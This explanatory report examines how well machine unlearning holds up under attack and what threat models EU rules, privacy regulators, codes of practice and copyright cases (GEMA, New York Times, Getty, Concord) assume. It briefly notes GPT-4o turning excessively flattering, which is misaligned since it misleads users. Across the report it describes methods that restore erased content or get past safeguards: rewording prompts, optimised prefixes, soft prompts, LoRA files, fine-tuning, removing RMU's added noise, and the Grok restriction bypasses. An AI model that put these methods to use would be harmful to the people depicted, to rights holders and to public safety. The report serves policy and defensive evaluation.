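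Lee and colleagues note that exact unlearning is impractical for large language models because of their size and the irregular shape of their loss. For now, developers settle for methods that approximate a retrained model without a proof. A privacy regulator might still value a certificate for a smaller model, such as one that scores loan applications, because the complaint in such a case is about the use of a person's record.

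### Content that returns through the prompt

Shumailov and co-authors argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even after perfect removal, someone can supply the missing information in the prompt, and a capable model can then use it as if it had always known it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that learn well from context.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. The models performed well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

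The test shows that removal doesn't stop a model from using text it is given, but it is weaker evidence of how much an attacker would gain. O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract could answer them easily, so the model added little. A more worrying case is a model that searches the web and combines information from many papers into a plan its user could not have worked out.

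The problem therefore matters most for hazardous knowledge whose parts are public, and for skills that build on abilities the developer wants to keep. A model that programs well and can read a description of a software flaw may work out how to exploit it, even if its training data contained no attacks. Image generators have a similar weakness with styles and faces, because a user can often supply an example picture.

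Even after content is removed from a model's weights, the model may be able to work it out from general knowledge or use it when a prompt supplies it. This matters least for arbitrary facts and exact wording. Nobody can work out a random phone number or a page of a novel from general knowledge, and anyone who can put it in the prompt already has it. Removing such content from the weights can therefore achieve most of what the person or publisher wants. For hazardous knowledge, a developer also needs controls on the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch those off.

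## What do regulators ask for now?

Most current rules concern what people can get out of an AI system, whether or not the content is still in the model's weights. Each rule therefore depends on an assumption about who is trying to get the content and how hard they try. Few rules call this assumption a "threat model", but their wording usually implies one.

### The European ban on intimate deepfakes and abuse imagery

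Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added these bans, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), in July 2026.

Many general image generators could make such pictures, so the reach of the bans depends on the conditions in Article 5(1a), which *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes. A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended to make this material. The provider of a general image generator or chatbot breaks it if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no "significant technical modification" of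 the system, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that it observes or others report.

Deployers, who use a system in their work, break the ban only if they use it in order to make such material, not if they get a forbidden image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo falls under criminal law instead. The Act puts most of the responsibility on the provider.

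These conditions imply an attacker who wants the images and tries to get round the safeguards but doesn't substantially re-engineer the system. Recital 12, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the articles, confirms that providers should allow for "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". An average-case test alone can't show that a provider has done this, because people who type ordinary prompts aren't trying to get round the safeguards.

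The word "reproducible" also fits an adversarial test better than an average over a random sample of prompts. If an unusual prompt produces a forbidden image every time, anyone who learns it can repeat the result, even though a random sample would almost certainly miss that prompt. A prompt that works only sometimes is harder to classify. If it succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one forbidden image, and Article 5(1a) doesn't specify how many attempts a provider must allow for.

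### Which safeguards are good enough?

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Of these, only data cleaning keeps content out of the weights, while refusal training and filters suppress it. The list is open-ended, so concept erasure could qualify too, but nothing in the recital requires removal. A provider can comply even if its model can still draw the images, as long as the rest of the system reliably stops users from getting them.

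Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of such output. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results. Because measures must match the state of the art, the standard will rise as methods improve. A provider relying on ESD or UCE today would have to explain why it chose methods that researchers had circumvented by 2023.

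Neither the article nor the recital sets a permitted leak rate. Article 5(1a) refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital allows safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If users made a million attempts a day and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 would still succeed. A regulator could judge that filter sufficient under the recital's wording or unreliable under the article's.

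The legal definition also differs from what erasure benchmarks measure, which is usually the number of pictures that contain nudity. The ban doesn't cover nude pictures of people who don't exist, cartoonish pictures, or pictures to which the person shown has explicitly consented, but it does cover a realistic nude of a real person whom the model never saw in training. A user of a "nudifier" app only has to upload an ordinary portrait, as *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains. Erasing a named person's face from the weights would do little against such a user, who supplies the face. A low nudity rate on text prompts is also weak evidence about a tool that edits photographs.

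On the day the bans took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how they apply. It will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices are non-binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

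### What is a significant technical modification?

Neither Article 5(1a) nor recital 12 defines this phrase, although it largely determines which adversarial tests are relevant. *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026), a joint position of the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, criticised legislators for rushing the new bans.

Rewording a prompt changes nothing in the system, so a provider must allow for it. The same seems true of using a prompt that someone else found by a gradient-guided search, because that takes only typing. Choosing a different sampler from a menu is hardly a technical modification either, yet in Lu and colleagues' tests it was sometimes enough to bring back a concept that UCE had erased. Training a model on a large collection of explicit pictures would very probably be a significant modification.

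Soft prompts and LoRA files are harder to classify. Making one takes some skill, but loading a finished file that someone has shared takes much less. If "significant" refers to the size of the change, a provider might have to account for both, because neither alters the existing weights. If it refers to the skill required, the answer could be different for the person who makes the file and the people who download it.

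In Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning on other subjects often brought erased concepts back. Fine-tuning is technical, but many customers do it for ordinary reasons, so a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable.

### Who answers for an open-weight model?

According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as if it were a new system. Under Recital 12, when someone reports a way round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system and its "release and distribution strategy". A company that runs a website can change its filter and watch for further misuse, while a developer who has published the weights can release a better version but can't recall the old copies.

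A regulator would still have to decide what the developer should have built in before release. Suppose an open-weight image generator comes with an output filter that anyone can switch off by editing one line of code. A regulator could consider this edit trivial and conclude that the developer should have foreseen it. The developer would then need safeguards in the weights themselves, and the experiments on fine-tuning would be directly relevant to whether those safeguards were adequate. Alternatively, the regulator could consider the edit a deliberate modification, which would make the person who edited the code responsible. In that case, a removable filter might be enough.

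Campaigners who support the ban disagree about how far it should reach. In the AlgorithmWatch policy brief *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but wanted careful limits to protect legitimate uses. AlgorithmWatch also warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. The reasoning, according to Köver, is that such liability would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

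Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 of them, including 46 women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Manipulated images of eight members were online at the time. Many of the other cases were pages that linked a politician's name to a nudifier app, or search results that remained after the content had gone. These figures show how exposed women in politics are, but a case for stricter rules on open-weight models would also need to show what share of the images came from those models, which these figures don't.

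### Grok and the value of trying

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). This did much to bring about the ban. X announced restrictions, but BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing the news outlet Politico, reported that they did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, tested the restrictions and found that users could still bypass them.

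None of this required access to Grok's weights. Part of the problem was that X had restricted only some ways of reaching the image generator. A tester who tried only a restricted route could have reported that the safeguard worked. A test of a safeguard therefore has to include every product through which users can reach the model. Unlearning benchmarks test a model on its own, so they don't attempt this.

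The AI Act's ban didn't exist yet, so the authorities relied on other laws. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Paul Weiss, lists formal investigations by the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority, and Britain's privacy and communications regulators. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, from Tech Policy Press, says this law could cover Grok because Grok was part of X, but may not cover separate nudification apps.

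Today, a bypass like the one AI Forensics found would be evidence against a provider under Article 5(1a), because any user could repeat it without modifying the system. A single bypass wouldn't prove a breach, since the law requires only reasonable safeguards and correction. But once a tester has reported it, the provider can no longer call it unforeseeable. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts for such images, but that people can get round those blocks too.

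Each member state's authority supervises the ban, and the Commission's AI Office coordinates their work. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. The Brussels Times reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. Individuals and organisations can submit complaints, so outside testers may supply much of the early evidence.

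### Who may run the tests?

Someone who tests whether a system makes illegal images may end up making them. For images of adults, a tester can work with volunteers whose explicit consent takes the pictures outside the ban, but no such solution exists for child sexual abuse material.

Under Recital 13 of the European Union's regulation, the ban should not prevent red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, if its purpose is to check compliance. But the exception applies only where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a lawful reason to handle such material. Whether a laboratory can run the test therefore depends on the criminal law of the country it works in.

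In November 2025, the British government proposed amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can generate child abuse imagery. Without that authorisation, a developer who ran such a test risked committing an offence, so evidence often came from images that had already spread online. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

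As announced, the British proposal permitted testing but did not require it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should not be optional. A voluntary system could leave the least careful developers untested, since they have the least reason to volunteer.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

Privacy regulators have to decide whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, and the model contains no personal data for anyone to have erased. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained how to decide this in its Opinion 28/2024.

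The board set two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not. Regulators assess both likelihoods by considering all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

This standard covers both ordinary use and attacks. If a customer asks an innocent question and receives a stranger's phone number, that counts against anonymity just as it would if an attacker had extracted the number. Only practical attacks count, because the GDPR considers cost, time and available technology. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and Hu and colleagues recovered unlearned content by training on related public text, so a regulator could reasonably include that method. If a company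 offers only a chat window, its customers can send prompts but can't fine-tune the model. The board similarly distinguishes between models the public can use and models only a company's employees can access.

The developer has to support the claim of anonymity with documents, including the results of tests against known attacks. These attacks include attempts to make the model reproduce its training data, to reconstruct that data, or to find out whether a certain person's records were in it. If a regulator can't confirm the claim from the documents, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability. A high Forget Quality on TOFU would not be enough, because that score is measured without any attack. The board also suggests letting people report that a model reproduces their data, so that the developer can consider making the model unlearn it.

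Later developments concern whose means of identifying people matter. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people concerned. On that reasoning, a model might be anonymous for a customer with a chat window but not for the developer who holds its weights. In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. EDRi and its partners warned that a narrower definition would weaken data protection, and in June 2026 they still treated the proposal as undecided.

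### Matching the attacker on dangerous knowledge

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

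The code has detailed rules on elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Evaluators should use state-of-the-art methods, which can include careful prompting, fine-tuning, additional tools and more computing time. They should be as good at eliciting dangerous behaviour as the people likely to misuse the model. Developers also have to test whether safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model.

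A low score on WMDP's multiple-choice questions would fall well short of this. Łucki and colleagues needed only five training examples to undo most of RMU's effect on that score. An evaluator who tested an open-weight model without fine-tuning it would not have matched even a poorly funded attacker. The case for fine-tuning is less obvious when customers can only prompt the model. Che and colleagues propose using it there as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve.

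The result also depends on which misusers the developer considers relevant. A student working alone and a well-funded laboratory need different things from a model, so an evaluation designed around the student may reveal little about misuse by the laboratory. The code applies only to providers who sign it, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most of the models in the unlearning experiments are far too small to fall under that chapter.

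In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the same problem with voluntary guidance. The second draft of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, released in January 2025, advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, measure the risk, and use red teams to test whether attackers could get round the safeguards.

NIST's draft also emphasises marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. By that measure, a leak that looks serious in a test may add little risk if the attacker had to supply much of the content.

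| Instrument | Protected interest | Implied attacker | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Dignity and privacy of the people shown; safety of children | A user who gets round safeguards without significant technical modification | The provider needs safeguards that demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely |
| Data Protection Board, Opinion 28/2024 | Privacy of people in the training data | Anyone using means reasonably likely to be used, as well as users who find the data by accident | A developer who claims anonymity must document that extraction is very unlikely |
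| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Public safety | The misusers relevant to each risk, with abilities that evaluators should match | The signatory must show thorough elicitation and safeguards that withstand attack |
| British testing proposals of November 2025 | Safety of children; dignity of adults | Someone who deliberately seeks illegal images | No duty to test; authorised organisations may do so |
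| NIST's draft misuse guidance | Public safety | The misusers whom the developer identifies | Voluntary; the developer measures the added risk and tests the safeguards |

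## How have courts treated content obtained by deliberate prompting?

Copyright holders often show that a model has learned their work by prompting it until it reproduces some of the text. AI companies reply that ordinary users would never write such prompts. The strength of that reply depends on what the law forbids. If the weights themselves are an unlawful copy, how someone extracted the text hardly matters, as long as it came from the weights. If the unlawful act is giving copies to users, a court has to consider how likely users are to receive them.

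### Nine songs and a simple question

GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT recited song lyrics. GEMA's prompts simply asked for the text or refrain of a song by its title, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour on nine German songs.

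The simple prompts helped GEMA prove that the model contained the lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them, and the court found the model's output too long and complex to match them by coincidence. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that made up each song. Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* explains that the court held that a work can be fixed in a model as numerical probabilities. A song's title supplies only a few words of the answer, so this evidence largely avoids the problem of attacks whose prompts already contain the content.

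The simplicity of the prompts also led the court to hold OpenAI responsible for the outputs. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI chose the training data, designed and ran the models, and so largely determined what they produced in reply to a simple prompt. Under that reasoning, a court could decide differently if the user supplied half the song and spent hours prompting for the rest.

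The Munich Regional Court treated memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to the user as two separate acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). A developer who only stops the model from outputting the lyrics would therefore prevent the second act but not the first. The judgment was not final, and SUISA expected it to go to higher courts (*Munich AI ruling in summary*, 2025).

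### Why an English judge found no copy

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy but held that the model's weights were not one, describing them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

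The Munich and London courts took very different views of what weights are, but they also had different evidence. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that it was enough that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. The English judge therefore did not have to decide what it would mean if a simple prompt reproduced a whole photograph.

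Getty had also brought a claim about outputs from specific prompts but dropped it after Stability blocked those prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. The court therefore did not rule on whether the prompts were ordinary. Blocking prompts doesn't change the model's weights and may not stop a reworded request. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal in the case as pending.

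The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court held that the model copies the songs because people can get the originals out of it. The court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also discard some detail. On this approach, extraction is the main evidence of what the weights contain. The court found separate infringements in training the model, in the memorised songs inside it, in offering it to the public and in its outputs.

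### Did the New York Times use ChatGPT or manipulate it?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint showed ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit*, 2024).

In a motion quoted in The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*, OpenAI said that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the recited passages, had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and had fed in parts of the articles it wanted back. OpenAI also said that nearly all of the passages were already on several public websites.

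The New York Times called OpenAI's hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false". According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the newspaper said that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to bring out the memorised text. It said it had simply used OpenAI's products to detect copying of its own work.

If the question is whether the model had memorised the articles, the number of attempts matters very little. Suppose that a model has never seen an article but is so good at guessing that it gets each next token right half the time. Its chance of reproducing a 100-token passage is

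$$0.5^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

That chance would be negligible even after 100,000 attempts. Prompting the model with the start of an article doesn't spoil the evidence either, if the tester counts only the text that the model adds. The model may have learned the text from other websites that carried it, but the output is still evidence that it learned the text.

OpenAI's complaints are stronger if the question is what readers receive, because someone who already has the opening of an article and is willing to try thousands of times is not a typical reader. The success rate also matters for that question, and nobody can calculate it from a list of successes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question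 the consultant who had worked on it.

### Twenty-four passages in 20 million chats

By then the case included other news publishers, and the court had ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. These gave both sides a large sample of what people really type, which unlearning researchers rarely have. In September 2026, OpenAI used the sample in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) to ask for judgment without a trial. The table gives OpenAI's account of four tests, including its opponents' own.

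| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | Over 68,000 outputs | No verbatim passages |
| Adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the works' content on average |
| The publishers' attempts to force recitation | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of each of those on average |

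The first result is a leak rate of 1.2 per million conversations. If the sample is representative, sampling error could put the true rate between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. That is very low, but OpenAI also reports that over a billion people use its models each week. If each person had one conversation a week, the models would recite about 1,200 passages a week.

A rate over all conversations can also hide how often a model recites content when people ask for it. Suppose one conversation in a million asks for a certain song and the model recites it every time. The overall rate would be 0.0001%, close to OpenAI's 0.00012%. OpenAI's expert ran the second study to test what happened when someone asked about an article. The study is useful evidence, but it found no recitation in a sample of only 710 works, so the model could still recite up to 0.42% of works under the same prompts. That would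 be about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works in which the publishers assert rights.

OpenAI describes its adversarial prompts as "extreme techniques no ordinary user would conceive of". The publishers' experts went further, using non-public models and settings that the consumer version of ChatGPT doesn't offer. Their results are better evidence of what the models had memorised than of what subscribers see. The averages also don't show the worst case, since an average of 4.4% could include a few articles that the models reproduced almost in full.

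In a July 2026 motion, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They said that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and that it had replaced over a million of the sampled conversations because of continuing deletions and 731,402 more because of a processing error.

The 1.7 million missing conversations that were replaced would have doubled the count of 24 only if they had contained about 14 recited passages per million, roughly 12 times the measured rate. The earlier deletions are a more serious problem because nobody can now check what those conversations contained. People who used ChatGPT to avoid a paywall may have been more likely to delete the conversation afterwards.

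A filter that OpenAI added to block recitation of protected books and articles makes the count harder to interpret. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those conversations are better evidence of what the models would recite without the filter, while later ones show what customers receive.

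The other feature is web search, which lets ChatGPT fetch an article and repeat some of it without having memorised any of it. Unlearning would not prevent this. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief on this distinction. The foundation argues that training the models was probably lawful but that reproducing fetched pages probably isn't.

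Under American law, even proven copying may be "fair use". Judges weigh, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI says that rare recitation of articles can't replace a newspaper, and compares the publishers' 4.4% with the 16% of a book that experts extracted in the Google Books case, where the court found fair use. Low leak rates support this argument even if the models did memorise articles.

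The publishers' own motion focuses on earlier stages of copying, such as collecting the articles and training on them. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the motion seeks judgment on outputs only against Microsoft, because the publishers want a decision on the disputed conversations before they press that claim against OpenAI. Judge Stein had not ruled on either side's motion by 2 November 2026, so the argument over manipulated prompts was still unresolved.

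### A promise about outputs

In a similar dispute, *Concord v Anthropic*, music publishers complained that the AI company Anthropic had trained its chatbot Claude on the lyrics of 500 songs and that Claude recited them. The parties settled part of the dispute when Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails to "prevent infringing outputs of copyrighted content" (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, 2025). The promise also covers future models, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). A judge approved the agreement in January 2025.

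That promise doesn't require Anthropic to remove lyrics from Claude's weights. Anthropic can keep it with a filter, even if an optimised prompt run on the model without the filter would produce the lyrics to every song. The agreement relies on reports of failure instead of a test before release. A publisher who finds that the guardrails have let lyrics through can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails*, the reply must explain how and when Anthropic will fix the problem, or state that it won't.

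The publishers kept fighting over training, and in March 2025 the judge refused to restrict it while the case went on. She also found gaps in their claim that Anthropic was liable for copying by its users, including questions about whether they had adequately alleged any such copying, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A rights holder's own test prompts can't easily establish copying by users, because they show what Claude can recite but not what its customers ask for. By October 2025, the publishers had revised their complaint, and the judge let the claims about users' prompts proceed. Loeb & Loeb report that the revised complaint described Anthropic as earning money each time a user requested lyrics and again each time Claude supplied them.

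### Which test fits which claim?

A claim that the weights contain a copy requires an adversarial test, and one reliable extraction can be enough. The tester has to rule out other sources of the text, so web search must be off, the prompt must not contain the passage, and the same method should fail on a comparable song or article published after the model's training ended. A low leak rate in ordinary conversations is not a defence to this claim, because the weights can contain a song even if no user asks for it.

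For a claim about outputs, the better evidence is an average-case test of the whole product, with its filters on and prompts like those users send. The tester should report the rate both among all users and among those who ask for the work. An adversarial test still matters if others can easily reuse the prompt. PPC Land reports that the news publishers' brief lists custom versions of ChatGPT such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". Those tools may fetch pages instead of drawing on the weights, but they show how one person's engineered instructions can be made available for everyone else to use. For personal data, Opinion 28/2024 already covers both ordinary use and attacks.

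GEMA and the Times relied on prompts, whereas many of the unlearning experiments changed the model. A claimant with an open-weight model could fine-tune it on other songs by the same writer and then ask for the disputed one. If the model recited it, the developer would argue that the claimant had altered the product. That argument is reasonable against a claim about outputs but much weaker against a claim about storage, provided that a model that never learned the song doesn't recite it after the same fine-tuning.

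## Which threat model should regulators and deployers require?

How a developer releases a model largely determines what attackers can do to it, so a threat model should start with the access people will have.

### Which tests fit which kind of access?

The table covers four common ways to offer a model. A programming interface lets a customer's own software send prompts.

| How people reach the model | Possible attacks | Matching tests | Strongest claim that a pass supports |
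|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or image service | Rewording, follow-up questions, uploaded text or pictures, prompts that someone found on another copy | Ordinary prompts and prompt attacks on the whole product, through every route open to users | Ordinary users see the content less often than a stated rate, and the tested attacks failed within a stated number of attempts |
| Programming interface | The same attacks, run automatically and with more control over settings | The same tests with repeated sampling, automated search and every setting on offer | The same claim, for a much larger number of attempts |
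| Fine-tuning service | All of these, after training on the customer's own examples | The same tests on copies that the tester has fine-tuned through the service, both for harmless purposes and to restore the content | The content did not return after stated kinds and amounts of training |
| Open-weight release | All of these, plus soft prompts, compression, changes to internal signals and unlimited fine-tuning, with any filters switched off | The same tests on the bare model, then soft prompts, compression and several kinds of fine-tuning, with a comparison model | The cheapest successful attack that testers found cost a stated amount |

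No row supports the claim that a model cannot produce the content. Each row includes the attacks and tests from the rows above it, because an attack with more access doesn't always recover more. The first three rows assume that the weights stay private. A thief who copies them has the access in the last row, and passing the prompt tests provides little evidence about what the thief could do.

A fine-tuning service can screen the examples that customers upload, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that defences which look for individual harmful examples or answers are fundamentally limited. Screening would also miss harmless questions like those that brought back forgotten names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. A tester should therefore use the service as a customer would and test the resulting model instead of judging the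 screening.

### When does the unlearning happen?

The order of training and unlearning matters too, as a dispute about RMU shows. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that removing the noise RMU adds to a model's internal signal restored about 71% of the lost accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and 45% on its cybersecurity questions.

One of the WMDP researchers replied in the comments that their paper mostly assumed a fine-tuning service, where the customer trains the model and the provider then unlearns the hazardous knowledge before letting the customer use it. The customer can send prompts but can't train the model again or access its internal signals. The paper does describe unlearning as a step that providers of closed models take before serving them, and Li and colleagues tested it under that assumption.

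This is a good defence against the attack in the post and Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning on five examples, as long as the provider always unlearns last. It is weaker against their optimised prefix, which needed no training. A customer who can't see the weights could search for such a prefix on a public RMU model and then try it on the service, though nobody has shown that it would work on a copy the provider unlearned separately. The WMDP team also published the weights of its RMU models, so anyone who downloads them can do everything in the last row of the table.

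A claim about unlearning should therefore state when the unlearning took place. If a provider applies unlearning to a model and tests it in January, and a customer fine-tunes it in March, the January test doesn't cover the fine-tuned model.

### Is the claim about the model or the product?

Most services put filters around a model, and a test of the service measures both together. Let $m$ be the share of attempts on which the model produces the content, and $f$ the share of those outputs that the filter misses. The share of attempts on which a user sees the content is

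$$\text{product leak rate} = m \times f$$

Suppose one company's model leaks on 20% of attempts and its filter misses 1% of the leaks. Another company's model leaks on 2% of attempts and its filter misses 10%. Both products leak on 0.2% of attempts. If both companies published their weights, people could run the models without the filters, and the first model would leak ten times as often as the second.

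If a filter blocks the content, a company can truthfully say that its product rarely shows it, even if the underlying model still produces it freely. That may be enough for the public, but it isn't evidence of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so a system may need to keep information that its developer has removed from the generator.

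A business that builds a website around a downloaded open-weight model has made a new product, and should test that product with its own filters and settings. Li and colleagues also suggest giving everyday users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. A provider that does this needs a separate test of who can obtain approval, because anyone who stole a researcher's account would bypass the unlearning completely.

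### Why not judge models on ordinary use?

Supporters of average-case tests can point out that much of the harm happens without an attacker. A chatbot that gives a stranger's phone number to one user in 100,000 will harm more people than one that gives it only to a skilled attacker after a week of work. Deeb and Roger list regular use as a separate threat model, measured by how often direct prompts reveal the content by accident.

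Another objection is that a worst-case standard may fail every model. *TamperBench* scores models from 0 to 1 on how fully they help with harmful requests. All 21 of its open-weight models could be pushed above 0.74 by an attack that reduced their general ability by no more than a tenth. The worst-case scores of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence were all between 0.86 and 0.90. If a regulator set the limit at 0.5, a developer who had worked hard on safeguards would get the same verdict as one who had done nothing, so the standard would give developers no reason to improve.

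Weaker attacks did reveal differences. When *TamperBench* limited the amount of training and the share of harmful data, the Booster defence lowered one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every tested version of the two defences in that experiment still scored at least 0.82. These defences train a model to refuse requests, not to lose knowledge, but unlearning has the same problem. Che and colleagues could undo every unlearning method that left a model useful.

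A test that every model fails is useless for ranking models, but it is still the right test when a developer claims that nobody can restore the unlearned content. If the developer's model fails, the claim is false. The regulator should then reject it and ask for a narrower claim that the developer can support, such as a leak rate in ordinary use.

### Why not judge them on the worst case?

The main argument for adversarial tests is that one person can find a prompt that recovers the unlearned content and share it with everyone else. If the search costs $10,000 and the finder posts the prompt on a forum where 10,000 people use it, the cost is a dollar each. An average over last month's prompts doesn't capture this risk, because nobody was using that prompt then.

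The case for testing against deliberate attacks is stronger for open-weight models because developers can't withdraw them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Deliberate modification is also common. The paper reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

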